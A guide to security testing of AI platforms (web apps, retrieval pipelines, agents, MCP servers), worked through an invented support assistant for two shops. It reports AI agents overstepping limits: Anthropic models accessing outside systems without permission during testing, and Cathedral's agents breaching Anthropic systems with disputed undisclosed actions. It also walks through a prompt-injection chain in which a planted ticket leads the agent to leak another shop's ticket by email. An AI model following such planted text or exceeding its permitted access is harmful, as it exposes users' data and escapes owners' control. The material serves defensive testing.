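# Security assessment of AI platforms: penetration testing of web applications, APIs, retrieval pipelines, agents and MCP servers

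## The parts of an AI platform and what a penetration test of one is

An AI platform is a language model together with the application, interfaces, data stores, agents and tools through which people use it. A penetration test is an attempt, with the owner's written permission and within agreed limits, to find weaknesses in the platform and prove that an attacker could exploit them. Much of what testers have long done for websites and office networks also applies here, because most of an AI platform is ordinary software. The new parts are the model, which takes instructions in plain language, and the software that lets the model's output trigger actions in other systems.

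### An example: a support assistant for two shops

The example platform is an invented customer-support assistant that two online shops, A and B, rent from the company that built it. Each shop is a tenant, meaning a customer organisation whose data must stay separate from that of others on the same platform. Staff at each shop log in through a browser and ask the assistant about orders, policies and complaints. The shops' customers have no login, but they can send messages through a web form, and every message becomes a ticket.

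The assistant draws on an index of 40,000 passages from both shops' manuals, policies and product pages. It also has three tools. The company runs the ticket search and refund tools itself, and the email tool belongs to an outside supplier.

### One request, from browser to answer

A worker at shop A asks the platform why an order is late and whether the customer is due a refund. The browser sends the question to the platform's API (application programming interface), the part of the application that takes requests from other programs. It also sends a token that identifies the worker and the shop. Code behind the API then applies access control, the rules and checks that decide what each user or program may read or do. Between the browser and the API, the request crosses a trust boundary, a point where data or requests pass from a less trusted party or component to a more trusted one. Users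 can alter anything their browser sends, so the API has to check every request afresh.

Next the platform looks for relevant documents. It has already cut them into chunks, passages that it stores and retrieves as single units, and computed an embedding for each, a list of numbers that represents the chunk's meaning. A database called a vector store holds these embeddings. The platform also computes an embedding for the worker's question, and the vector store returns the chunks whose embeddings are closest to it. Adding these chunks to the model's input before it answers is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). In the example, both shops' chunks sit in one index with a tenant label on each, so only filtering the search by that label keeps one shop's chunks out of the other's results.

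The application then assembles the prompt, a single long text that is the model's only input. It contains the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), the conversation so far, the retrieved chunks, a description of each tool, and the question.

The model only produces text, so the application has to arrange for any tools to run. The model's output may include a tool call, which is a structured request to run a function. In this example, the call is for a ticket search with the order number filled in. The application passes the call to the tool, adds the result to the prompt and runs the model again. The next output may be another tool call or the final answer. A model that works in this loop, choosing and carrying out steps with little or no human action between them, is an agent.

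The example platform connects its tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open protocol that the AI company Anthropic introduced in November 2024. The US National Security Agency's guidance, *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), describes it as the de facto standard for such connections. The release notes for the current version (Model Context Protocol, 2026) report close to half a billion downloads of the main developer kits a month.

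MCP has three roles, which Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) sets out. The host is the AI application: it coordinates the model, keeps the full conversation, enforces security policy and handles users' consent. For each outside connection the host creates a client, and each client communicates with exactly one server. A server is a program that offers tools, data or prompt templates. The example platform's host therefore runs two clients. One connects to the company's own MCP server, which offers ticket search and refund, and the other to the supplier's MCP server, which offers email. (NSA calls the server the orchestrator, because it matches requests to tools, whereas the specification makes the host the coordinator. With a supplier's diagram it is worth asking which program the word refers to.)

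Under the specification, no server should be able to read the whole conversation or see into another server. The host is responsible for enforcing this, and hosts vary in how they do it. NSA warns that servers with no direct link between them can still receive information that a client shares too freely. According to Model Context Protocol's introductory documentation, the application also merges the tools of all its servers into a single list for the model, so the supplier's description of its email tool ends up in the same prompt as the company's own instructions.

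Finally, the web application puts the model's answer into a page. The browser may treat parts of that answer as links, images or code, so the application should also check the model's output before using it.

### Instructions and data share one channel

In its taxonomy of attacks on AI systems, NIST (2025), the US standards institute, traces many of the security flaws in language-model applications to the fact that data and instructions reach the model through the same channel. Anyone who controls some of the data can therefore insert instructions. Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions in this way.

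A prompt injection is direct if the user types it, as when a worker at shop A tries to persuade the assistant to exceed its refund limit. It is indirect if it arrives in a document, web page or tool result. An indirect attacker needs no account on the platform, and NIST notes that the person harmed is often the user. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre lists web pages, documents, emails and tickets as possible carriers. On the example platform, then, anyone who can fill in the web form can get text into the model's prompt.

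NIST compares the flaw to SQL injection, a decades-old attack in which text entered in a form field runs as a database command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), David C argues that the comparison is dangerous. Parameterised queries prevent SQL injection by ensuring that the database engine never interprets the input as a command. A language model has no inherent boundary between instructions and data that a fix could enforce, because it only predicts the next token, a fragment of text, from all the text before it. David C thinks it very possible that nobody will ever fully prevent prompt injection, and proposes treating the model as a confused deputy, the term for a program that an attacker tricks into using its own privileges for someone who lacks them.

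The disagreement is smaller than it looks, since NIST also suggests designing systems on the assumption that a model attackers can reach will produce malicious output. Under either position, a tester usually needs to show what a misled model can access, because models are expected to be misled and proving only that is seldom enough for a finding. David C defines the worst case as whatever an attacker could do with direct access to the same tools.

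### The same input can give different results

A missing access check in a web application usually fails the same way every time, but a model may ignore an injected instruction nine times and follow it on the tenth. One cause of this variation is sampling, in which the software picks each token partly at random. Settings such as temperature affect how random the choice is.

Context is another cause. NSA describes two travel assistants that receive the same request. One links it to an earlier email about holiday plans, and the other treats it as new. An attacker who can alter that history can influence the outcome. The model may also change during the test. NAAIMES, a network of nine countries and the European Union that works on AI measurement, warns in its guidance *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) that a provider's configuration changes can alter a model's behaviour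 in ways that are hard to detect from overall scores.

One failed attempt therefore proves little. OWASP AI Exchange's *AI security testing*, a guide from the software-security community OWASP, recommends that testers repeat their attempts and report how often they succeed, instead of a single pass or fail. It also recommends using the same model version, prompts, tools, permissions and configuration as the live system. Attack rates measured on a different configuration may not apply to that system.

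### How the kinds of assessment differ

A vulnerability scan is the quickest kind. A program sends known attack patterns to a system and compares the responses with the signatures of known weaknesses. NIST's *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* (2008) says that scans find surface vulnerabilities, meaning weaknesses that exist in isolation. It also warns of high false positive rates, so an expert has to interpret the results. On the example platform, a scan could reveal that the web server runs an outdated library, but it would probably miss that ticket search returns shop B's tickets to shop A, because no signature records which tickets belong to which shop.

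A penetration test goes further and tries to get in. NCSC's *CHECK penetration testing* defines it as a way of gaining assurance about a system by "attempting to breach some, or all, of that system's security" with the tools and techniques an adversary might use. NIST's 2008 guide adds that most such tests look for combinations of vulnerabilities that give more access than any single one would. The guide divides the work into planning, discovery, attack and reporting, with testers returning from attack to discovery because each success exposes more of the system. A good result specifies the account the tester started from, the steps they took and the record they read. Testing requires skilled labour and puts the system at some risk, which experienced testers can reduce but not eliminate.

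AI red teaming is harder to define. In Carnegie Mellon University's *Supporting NIST's Development of Guidelines on Red Teaming for Generative AI* (2024), Professor Heidari argued that significant questions remained about what precisely a red-teaming exercise entails. OWASP AI Exchange uses the term for simulated attacks on AI systems, including attempts to get past a model's safeguards, and treats conventional penetration testing as a separate strategy. A red team might try to make the support assistant insult a customer, which would be a failure even though no data leaked. Red teaming can show which attacks work on a model and how often. Because the term covers so much, a buyer should ask what the team attacked and through which routes.

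NAAIMES defines model evaluation as presenting a model with a set of tasks, usually to measure its capabilities. An evaluation could show how often the assistant states the refund policy correctly. NAAIMES leaves red-team testing out of the scope of its guidance, and NIST's evaluation programme ARIA makes a similar distinction. GovCIO Media's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated* describes model testing as assessing whether a system performs as advertised, and red teaming as probing adversarial or malicious use. Evaluation does have one direct security use, which OWASP AI Exchange recommends: detecting whether someone has permanently altered a model's behaviour by poisoning the model or its data.

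A penetration test of an AI platform combines red teaming's attacks on the model with the conventional penetration test's aim of proving a breach. OWASP AI Exchange divides RAG systems into layers for ingestion, indexing, retrieval, prompt assembly and output, and agent systems into layers for the model's reasoning, tool execution, infrastructure and communication between agents. A tester can examine many of these layers without prompting the model.

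### Why prompt tests and web tests need each other

Suppose the example platform has two weaknesses. The model sometimes follows instructions contained in tickets. And the ticket search tool takes the shop's number from the tool call without comparing it with the worker's login. A tester could join them like this:

1. The tester places a canary in a ticket at shop B. A canary is a harmless, unique marker whose appearance somewhere else proves a leak or an action.
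2. Posing as a customer of shop A, the tester submits a ticket through the web form. Its text contains an instruction to look up the shop B ticket and email it to a mailbox that the tester controls.
3. From a test account at shop A, a colleague asks the assistant to summarise the new tickets. Ticket search returns the tester's ticket, and its text enters the prompt.
4. The model produces a second ticket search call, this time with shop B's number. The company's MCP server can read both shops' tickets, and it returns the one with the canary.
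5. The model calls the email tool. If the canary arrives in the tester's mailbox, the platform has failed the test.

A prompt-only test sends text to the model and grades the replies. It could well detect the model writing a call for shop B's ticket. But with no real server behind the model, the test can't show whether the server would have refused the call, so the report would probably record an odd reply with no data exposed.

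A web-only test covers the login, the pages and the public API, where every check works. For example, a worker at shop A who changes the shop number in a request gets an error. The ticket search server is behind the API, where browsers can't reach it. A web tester who examined it would notice the missing check, but might reasonably rate it as low severity because only the platform's own host sends requests there.

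Both ratings are defensible, but together the two weaknesses let a stranger read one shop's tickets. The stranger's request bypasses the API and goes through the model to a server that accepts whatever the host sends. NIST's 2008 guide warned that several low-risk vulnerabilities can present a higher risk when combined, and OWASP AI Exchange recommends integrated testing of agents for the same reason. The most effective repair is to have ticket search compare the shop number with the worker's login, because the attack then fails even when the model follows the planted text. A stricter system prompt would only make the attack less reliable.

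### The order of work

An assessment that covers the whole path runs roughly as follows, though testers often return to an earlier step when they learn something new.

1. Decide what to test, obtain permission to test (the owner's written consent), and agree the rules of engagement, the document that fixes targets, methods, times, contacts, data handling and stop conditions.
2. Map the system and its trust boundaries, and plan the tests.
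3. Test the web application and API around the model.
4. Test the retrieval pipeline.
5. Test the agent and its tool calls.
6. Test the MCP servers as network services, then their tool descriptions, updates and combinations.
7. Measure the attacks that succeed only some of the time.
8. Have people review the findings that automated tools and AI systems produce.
9. Rate and report the findings, fix the weaknesses and retest.
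10. Have independent people validate the assessment, and settle what its results can and cannot establish.

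## Deciding what may be tested and getting permission

Scoping has four steps: stating the objective, listing every component and its owner, getting consent from each owner whose consent is required, and writing the rules of engagement. The list comes before consent because testers need to know who owns a component before they can get permission to test it.

### Stating the objective

An objective should be a question that the test can answer. "Test the assistant for prompt injection" is a poor objective because the answer is almost certainly that injection sometimes works. A better objective for the example platform is to find out whether anyone outside shop B can read shop B's tickets, or whether anyone can cause a refund or an email that no worker requested. Testers with this objective will follow a successful injection through to the ticket search or the refund tool, where the harm would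 occur.

The owner should also say which results don't matter. OWASP AI Exchange advises testers to remove attacks whose success the owner would accept, but to keep them in case the owner's tolerance changes. The company might accept that a worker can make the assistant swear, which would give testers more time to test the tickets and refunds.

### Listing the components and their owners

Suppose the company runs the example platform on virtual machines rented from a cloud host and reaches the model through a provider's API.

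| Component | Owner | What the testers need |
|---|---|---|
| Web application, API, MCP host and the company's MCP server | The company | The company's written consent |
| Virtual machines and the vector store on them | The company, on the cloud host's hardware | The company's consent, within the cloud host's testing rules |
| Model | The model provider | A test that fits the provider's terms, or the provider's written consent |
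| Email MCP server | The supplier | The supplier's written consent |
| Manuals, policies and tickets | Shops A and B | Each shop's agreement before testers copy or read them |

The company can't authorize a test of the supplier's email server. Its contract lets it send email through that server, but the server probably handles other customers' email too, and the company can't give testers permission to try to access that.

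Testers need the customer's consent even if the cloud host generally allows testing. Microsoft requires outside testers to have explicit written permission from the resource owner, recorded in the service agreement before work begins, and does not grant that permission on a customer's behalf.

The model is the awkward case. A tester may have no interest in the provider, yet every planted ticket ends up in a prompt that the provider's model processes. The provider's terms therefore apply even when the target is the company's own code. For MCP, OpenAI (2026) makes a similar point in the terms of its Safety Bug Bounty, which pays outsiders for reports of AI-specific risks: any MCP testing must comply with the terms of third parties. (Not everyone asks first: one internet-wide survey tested MCP servers without contacting their owners.)

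### What cloud hosts allow

The big cloud hosts no longer require approval for every test. Microsoft dropped pre-approval for Azure, its cloud platform, in June 2017. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, lets customers test resources in their own accounts without approval, but forbids them to assess AWS's own services. Microsoft encourages attempts to break out of some shared services, provided the tester works from their own tenant, stops once they succeed and reports it.

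Microsoft's bans matter more in daily work. They cover denial-of-service testing of any kind, automated testing that generates excessive traffic, and the use of other people's credentials, including those already leaked publicly. If a search of the example index returns a chunk containing the supplier's API key, the tester should report the key without trying it.

Whether AWS customers need permission to test depends on the service. AWS's *Vulnerability Reporting* waives approval only for "listed services". A copy of the list published by Cobalt, a penetration-testing company, includes virtual machines, several databases and the OpenSearch search service. Bedrock, Amazon's service for hosted models, is not on that copy, so customers who use it should ask AWS before testing. AWS's *Load and penetration / security testing policies for Connect Customer*, which covers a hosted contact-centre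 product, prohibits customer penetration tests. Red-team exercises and simulated phishing need a request form, and AWS wants at least 14 business days' notice of network stress tests that exceed its limits.

The rules also vary by region. Azure China asks for approval with at least seven days' notice, although the same page still includes a statement that customers don't need pre-approval. When guidance conflicts like this, it is sensible to apply.

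Microsoft also reserves the right to interrupt any attack in progress, even if it is part of a valid test. Testers should keep the signed permission and a description of the targets ready to send, because otherwise a flagged test may be delayed for days.

### What model providers allow

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* bars users from deliberately bypassing the guardrails in its products without Anthropic's prior consent, and gives jailbreaking (getting a model to ignore its safety rules) and prompt injection as examples. It also permits security testing with the consent of the system's owner. It is unclear whose consent is required when a company tests its own assistant, built on Anthropic's model Claude. On one reading, the planted ticket is an attack on the company's ticket search, and the company has consented. On the other, any prompt injection of Claude is an attack on Anthropic's product,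 so Anthropic must consent.

The first reading seems closer to the policy's purpose, but the wording supports both. Anthropic may suspend accounts that it suspects of violations, and a suspension could leave both shops without the assistant during working hours. The company should therefore ask Anthropic in writing. If Anthropic agrees to a separate account for the tests, they are also less likely to disrupt live traffic.

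OpenAI's position is similar. Its services agreement forbids business customers to bypass protective measures or safety mitigations, and its help pages point to a disclosure policy that explains how to request permission. OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty accepts reports of third-party text hijacking its agents if the attack works at least half the time, but excludes general jailbreaks. That threshold may suit a programme that has to sort reports from many strangers. The company whose platform is being tested shouldn't adopt it, because an attacker whose malicious ticket works one time in ten can send ten tickets.

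A gateway adds another party to ask for permission. OpenRouter's *Red Teaming* requires prior approval for adversarial tests of the models OpenRouter resells access to, on the grounds that most providers' terms don't support such tests. Microsoft, by contrast, encourages customers to try to bypass system-prompt restrictions within their own tenant. If the example platform switches to a second provider's model when the first is busy, one provider may welcome a test with the planted ticket while the other requires consent for it.

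Testers who use a model as a tool must make a further application. Under Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, penetration testing requires Red Team Access, a tier for which the testing firm itself must apply. Work for clients then needs a second approval. Anthropic aims to make the first decision in two weeks, though high demand currently makes reviews slower. Its target for the second is about one week. A firm that applies on the day it signs the contract could be delayed by a month.

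The programme generally requires Anthropic to retain data from client work, so the client needs to know what the testers will paste into the model. Under a comparable scheme, Daybreak, OpenAI weighs identity, intended use and risk before reducing refusals.

### The law and safe harbours

The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and the UK Computer Misuse Act 1990 both make it an offence to access a computer without permission. A commissioned tester's main protection is therefore the signed consent, which protects the tester only within its limits. In May 2022 the US Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research under the American act. That policy doesn't stop a company from suing, and it has no force abroad. When the shops, the cloud host and the supplier are in different countries, the company needs a lawyer to say which laws apply.

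Independent researchers usually have no contract, so many companies offer them a safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action against people who test in good faith and follow the rules. Microsoft offers one through its bounty scheme. The company's testing rules expressly cover AI services, but it keeps the right to respond to anything that looks malicious, whatever the tester's intent.

In bug bounty rules published by 2024, OpenAI told researchers to use only their own accounts. If they came across other people's data, they were to stop, report it and delete every copy. OpenAI denied safe harbour to anyone who used threats to get a response.

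A safe harbour promise binds only the company that makes it. If a tester working under OpenAI's rules damages a supplier's email server, the supplier can still sue. Researchers also shouldn't assume that the safe harbour covers activities the rules exclude, such as jailbreaks under OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty.

### The Cathedral dispute

In October 2026, Cathedral, a months-old security startup, reported that its AI agents had got into Anthropic's internal business systems in under 12 hours. *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026) describes the exercise as part of Anthropic's vulnerability disclosure programme, which allows outsiders to test its systems. The agents exploited third-party software for administration, sales, HR and IT. According to Cathedral's draft report, they reached salary and job-offer details, meeting transcripts and Slack messages about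 Anthropic's advanced models.

Anthropic confirmed access to a limited set of sales, HR and IT systems, and said that the agents never reached customers' conversations with Claude, source code or model weights. According to Tangermann (2026), in *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours*, Anthropic also said that Cathedral had spent days failing to break into Anthropic's own software before turning to the suppliers' products. Anthropic's monitoring flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and the company cut off access the same day.

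The two timings may both be right if Cathedral counted only the hours its agents spent on the route that worked.

Anthropic and Cathedral disagree more sharply about Cathedral's conduct. Anthropic accused Cathedral of breaking some of the programme's rules, not disclosing everything it had done inside the systems, and overstating what the findings meant for national security. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports these accusations in *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), which summarises reporting by the *Washington Post*. Cathedral replied that it had kept data access to the absolute minimum, in line with good research practice. It saw the findings as evidence of a serious gap between new attack capabilities and the defences around important American technology.

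Alex Stamos, chief information security officer at the AI company Cognition, reviewed the draft at the *Post*'s invitation. He judged that Cathedral had found a significant problem and that Anthropic could have managed its outside software better. His assessment supports Cathedral's account of the weakness, but it doesn't settle whether Cathedral followed the rules.

Public accounts don't name the software vendors or the vulnerabilities, or establish whether the vendors had consented. Anthropic could invite researchers to test its own systems, but a flaw in a supplier's product raises the same consent problem as the email server in the example. A scope should therefore state whether testers may follow a path into third-party software and where they must stop. The rules should also require the tester to keep a time-stamped log of every action and hand it over at the end. If the tester is accused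 of undisclosed activity, the two parties can at least compare the log with the target's own records.

### Choosing the conditions of the test

The first choice is whether to test in production or on a copy. Production has the real permissions, filters and history, so results there apply directly to the live system. But it also has real customers, and a poisoned document could mislead a worker at shop A within minutes. On a copy, testers can corrupt the index, trigger refunds and start again.

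Tests on a copy can give misleading results, though. If the copy contains only one shop, no test on it can reveal a leak between shops. Testers usually do most of the work on a close copy, then confirm the important results on the live platform with test accounts, as long as doing so harms nobody.

Testers can start with no inside knowledge of the platform, partial knowledge, or full knowledge. Starting with none is a fair way to test how much the platform reveals to a stranger and whether anyone notices the probing. However, the tester has only days for discovery, while a criminal may have months. Partial knowledge, such as an employee's login and the user manual, is suitable for testing what dishonest staff could do.

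Testers find more per day when they have full knowledge of the system, and some tests require it. For example, OWASP AI Exchange recommends sending tool calls directly to the access-control layer and querying the vector store with different tenants' credentials, both of which would be hard for an outsider. Any blind testing has to happen before the testers see diagrams of the system.

Owners also have to decide whether to share source code and system prompts, and they often hesitate because these are trade secrets. With the code, a tester could spot in an hour that ticket search never compares the shop number with the worker's login. Comparing the system prompt with the code shows which rules exist only as instructions to the model. If the refund limit is one of them, the tester knows to try to make the model exceed it. Encrypted storage and a deletion date address most of the worry about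 secrecy. The tester still has to prove on a running system any weakness that the code suggests.

Real data has a strong advantage because it contains real mistakes. If an old import gave 200 of shop B's chunks the wrong tenant label, invented documents would not reveal it. But real tickets contain names, addresses and complaints, and a test would copy them into prompts, logs and screenshots. For the example platform, invented tickets combined with the shops' actual manuals and policies give most of the benefit of real data. Company staff can check the labels on the live index separately and give the testers only the number of errors.

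### Rules of engagement for an AI platform

The rules of engagement put these decisions in writing, and for an AI platform they need several entries that a website's wouldn't.

One is a spending cap. Suppose each attempt on the example agent takes three model runs of 10,000 tokens. Running 200 attacks 20 times each would then use 120 million tokens, or $600 at an assumed price of $5 per million. That is affordable, but an agent stuck in a loop overnight could cost far more. Heavy testing can also use up a request quota shared with the shops' workers, causing an accidental denial of service.

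Test documents can remain in the system after the test ends. Deleting a planted manual from the source folder may leave its chunks in the index, and OWASP AI Exchange recommends checking that deletion also removes them from the index and any retrieval cache. If the agent keeps notes between conversations, a planted instruction can persist there too. Testers should put a canary (a unique, searchable string) in every planted item and record the item in an inventory. At the end of the test, they should search the index, caches, agent memory and ticket system for each canary.

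Some tool actions, such as sending an email, can't be undone, and a refund may be hard to recover. The copy's refund tool should therefore connect to a payment provider's test mode, and its email tool should deliver only to the testers' mailboxes. These restrictions have to be in the tool or the network, because a system prompt instruction to avoid real customers is the kind of control the testers are trying to defeat.

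The same goes for AI agents that testers use as attackers. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that some of its models had accessed outside systems without permission during security evaluations (Axios, *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing*, 2026). A misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. A firewall that allows connections only to the addresses on a target list would probably have prevented this, but a written list alone wouldn't have.

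Logs also collect personal data. The application, the model provider, the MCP server and the tester's own tools may each keep a copy of the same prompt. The rules should specify who holds each copy, how long they keep it and who can delete it.

For the example platform, testers stop and call the company's contact if any of these happens:

1. They see a real person's data.
2. A test email, refund or document reaches anyone outside the test.
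3. A tool or an attacking agent contacts an address that isn't on the target list.
4. Spending reaches the cap, or the live assistant slows down.
5. They find signs that a real attacker is, or has been, in the system.

For the first case, Microsoft's rules are a good model. They require the tester to stop at once, notify the owner, delete the data and acknowledge the access in the report. To keep the finding provable, the tester can record the time, account and ticket number without keeping the ticket's contents.

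### A one-page scope for the example platform

The objective is the one set out above. The testers work on a copy of the platform that contains invented tickets and, with both shops' agreement, their real manuals and policies. They work without documents for half a day, then receive the source code, system prompt and diagrams. The model provider has agreed in writing to the prompt injection tests.

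| Component or activity | In scope? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Web application and API, with two worker accounts per shop | Yes | One shop's worker may be able to reach the other's data |
| Public ticket form | Yes | It gives a stranger a route into the prompt |
| Document intake and vector store | Yes | One index holds both shops' chunks |
| MCP host and the company's MCP server | Yes | They can read both shops' tickets and issue refunds |
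| Stand-in for the email server, with the same tool descriptions | Yes | It shows how the host treats the supplier's tool without touching the supplier's machine |
| The supplier's real email server | No | The supplier has not consented |
| The provider's own systems and the cloud host's infrastructure | No | The company can't consent for either |
| Denial of service and phishing of staff | No | Neither would help to answer the objective |
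| Rude or inaccurate replies | No | The company accepts this risk for now |

The 20 tester-days divide as follows.

| Work | Days | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Mapping and planning | 2 | Includes the half-day without documents |
| Web application and API | 4 | Every request passes through here, and failures are usually repeatable |
| Retrieval pipeline | 3 | A single filter separates the shops' documents |
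| Agent and tool calls | 4 | The worst outcomes in the objective happen here; the last half-day is on the live platform |
| Company's MCP server | 2 | It has only two tools, but wide access |
| Tool descriptions, updates and combinations | 1 | The stand-in makes these tests quick to set up |
| Repeated runs to measure success rates | 1 | Software does most of the running |
| Reviewing findings and writing the report | 2 | A person has to reproduce each important result |
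| Retest | 1 | Covers the main fixes only |

The half-day of testing on the live platform uses two test shops created for it. Testing stops once ticket search returns a canary from the wrong shop, before any email is sent. The 20 days don't include independent validation, because it has to be done by people who didn't produce the findings.

Someone could reasonably move a day from the web application to the agent, particularly if the company had a good web test in the past few months. Taking days from the retest would be a mistake, since the company would then have to assume that its repairs work. If the supplier consents later, its server will need its own testing days. Until then, the plan's coverage matrix, which records what testers have and haven't examined, should mark that server as untested.

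## Mapping the system and planning the tests

The first two of the 20 tester-days go to drawing a map of the platform and planning tests from it.

### Drawing the data flow

Testers take one request, such as the question about the late order, and follow it through the platform. They draw a box for each program or data store and an arrow for each movement of data. Beside each arrow, they note what it carries and whose credentials the receiving program uses to act on it. For the arrow from the MCP host to the company's MCP server, the note would be "tool call with a shop number; server reads tickets through its own database account, which covers both shops". The note doesn't include the worker's identity, so they plan to test whether a worker at shop A can get shop B's tickets.

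They then mark the trust boundaries. Some are obvious, such as those between the browser and the API or between the public form and the ticket database. The boundary between the model and the host is easy to miss because the two seem like one product. But a stranger's ticket can influence the model's output, so the host should check a tool call as carefully as the API checks a browser's request.

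The testers draw a first map during their half-day without documents, correct it from the code and diagrams, and then compare it with the network connections that the copy actually makes. Sometimes they find a connection that nobody drew, such as one to an outside logging service that receives every prompt. The service's owner hasn't consented to testing, so the testers add the service to the map but don't test it for now.

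### Where outside text gets in

OWASP AI Exchange recommends listing every external input, including retrieved documents and tool results, before testing starts. On the example platform, the list has five entries.

| Text that reaches the model | Who can write it |
|---|---|
| The worker's questions and the earlier conversation | The worker, or whoever wrote the text that the worker pastes in |
| Tickets, through ticket search | Anyone on the internet |
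| Chunks of manuals, policies and product pages | Shop staff, and manufacturers whose product text the shops copy |
| Refund results and error messages | The company and its payment provider |
| The email tool's description and results | The supplier |

The second column determines how much testing each entry needs. Product text can look internal even when it came from outside the shop. Any notes the agent keeps between conversations need their own entry.

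### What the model can cause

The model can trigger four actions: a ticket search, a refund, an email, and the display of an answer in the worker's browser. Displaying the answer counts as an action because the browser may load an image from an outside address as soon as the page opens, and that address can contain stolen data.

Tools can also send data out in ways their names don't suggest. *Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation*, an entry in the US non-profit MITRE's public catalogue of attacks, describes attackers hiding data in the inputs of legitimate tools. The data can leave in an email, a shared document, a customer record or a generated image. Testers should therefore list every field that a tool accepts and who can see its contents afterwards. For example, the refund tool can leak data if it has a free-text reason field that appears in the customer's confirmation.

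MITRE's *Tool Definitions* describes how attackers also list an agent's tools to learn which data it can reach and how they could exfiltrate it. During the half-day without documents, a tester can ask the assistant what tools it has and later compare its answer with the host's configuration.

Five inputs and four actions make 20 pairs, too many to test equally well. Pairs that start with a stranger's text and end in an irreversible action should come first, so tickets leading to emails or refunds rank above a worker's question leading to a ticket search. For each chosen pair, the testers write down what they will place where, what they will watch, and what result counts as failure. For a ticket that leads to a refund, failure means that the payment provider's test mode records a refund no worker requested, but a reply that only offers a refund doesn't count. Settling this before the first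 run stops a tester from deciding afterwards that an odd reply was a successful attack.

### The dangerous combination

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, warns that an attacker can easily steal data from an agent that has access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate externally. The tester marks on the map which of these each part of the platform supplies. This takes about ten minutes.

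| Part | Private data | Untrusted content | Way to send data out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ticket search | Yes | Yes | No |
| Document search | Yes, internal policies | Yes, copied product text | No |
| Refund | No | No | Only if customers see the free-text reason |
| Email | No | Yes, the supplier's text | Yes |
| Answer page | No | No | Yes, if it loads outside images |

The columns matter more than the rows because the host offers all the tools to one model. Ticket search and email each look reasonable alone, but together they complete the combination. Willison argues that MCP makes this more likely by encouraging people to mix tools from different sources. A single tool can also fill more than one column. Willison's example is GitHub's MCP server, which could read public issues filed by an attacker, read private code repositories, and publish data through pull requests. In a 2026 post, Willison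 makes a similar point about the web-fetching tool in Anthropic's Claude, which can read hostile instructions and leak data through the addresses it visits. Anthropic had built in a protection, but the researcher Ayush Paul found a flaw in it.

An attack on Cline, an AI coding tool, closely resembles the ticket problem. According to AgentWiki's *lethal trifecta*, the attacker put a prompt injection in the title of a GitHub issue, which an AI bot read in order to sort it. The attacker then stole the credentials for publishing Cline's software package, which led to a malicious version of the package. The bot's job was only to sort issues, but it could run commands in an environment where those credentials were accessible.

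Removing any one of the three breaks the combination. Willison reports that vendors have usually blocked the route by which data leaves. This is hard on the example platform because the attacker is the customer who opened the ticket, so restricting the email tool to that customer would still allow the attack. Repairing the missing check in ticket search would protect shop B's tickets, but the attacker could still ask for the tickets of shop A's other customers, which the worker is entitled to read. Requiring a worker to approve each email's recipient and text would help more, as long as workers read what they approve.

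Filters on incoming text are a weaker defense. Willison considers a product that catches 95% of attacks a failure by the standards of web security. If each malicious ticket independently had a 5% chance of getting through, an attacker who sent 20 would have about a 64% chance of getting at least one through.

The check covers only data theft. A fraudulent refund requires untrusted content and a refund tool, but no access to private data or way to send data out. Testers should therefore also look for any route from untrusted content to an action that costs money or changes a record.

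### What the published guides offer

Several bodies publish lists of risks and methods that help testers find what their own map missed. OWASP alone has several.

The OWASP AI Testing Guide comes closest to a checklist. Srivastava, in *OWASP AI Testing Guide (AITG)*, dates version 1.0 to November 2025, and OWASP still classes the guide as an incubator project. The guide's files contain 32 tests: 14 for the application, seven for the model, six for infrastructure and five for data. OWASP's *AI Exchange* is a separate 384-page work that its contributors revise continuously.

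OWASP also keeps three top-ten lists. OWASP (2026) announced a new edition of the list for language-model applications in September. The list for agents, first published in December 2025, covers what *OWASP Now Has Two AI Top 10s* (Utter, 2026) calls the execution layer, as opposed to the model layer. The MCP list is still in beta. The Cloud Security Alliance (CSA), an industry body, worked with the AI Exchange on a red-teaming guide for agents, published in May 2025. MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026) is a full catalogue of attacks on AI systems, with 16 tactics (attackers' aims, such as gaining access or stealing data) and many techniques under each.

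| Guide | Version | What it gives a tester | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| OWASP AI Testing Guide | 1.0 | Named tests and a chapter on threat modelling | Any test named for MCP |
| OWASP AI Exchange | No fixed edition | Procedures for retrieval and agents, and rules on coverage | Conventional penetration testing |
| OWASP list for language-model applications | 2026 | Shared names for the main risks | Step-by-step tests |
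| OWASP list for agents | First published December 2025 | Risks that arise when a model acts | Step-by-step tests |
| OWASP list for MCP | Beta, entries dated 2025 | Risks such as poisoned tools and unapproved servers | Step-by-step tests |
| CSA agentic red teaming guide | May 2025 | Structured attack exercises for agents | The ordinary website around the agent |
| MITRE ATLAS | 2026.07 | Techniques, labelled by type of system and by maturity | Pass or fail criteria |

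The edition matters because the same code can refer to different risks. In the 2025 list for language-model applications, LLM06 was excessive agency, which means giving a model more power to act than it needs. Constantin (2026) reports in *The hardest AI security problems now live in what an agent is ...* that this risk has since risen to third place. In the 2026 list, as described in *OWASP Top 10 for LLM (2026)是什麼？* (chichi0513, 2026), LLM06 is unbounded consumption, or running up someone's computing bill. A report that says only "LLM06: no findings" could refer to either risk. The official site hasn't always made clear which edition is current. In mid-August, the blogger Eric (2026), in *OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 全覽*, found that OWASP's main page for the list still showed the 2025 edition, with a statement that no newer one existed, while another official page offered the 2026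 edition.

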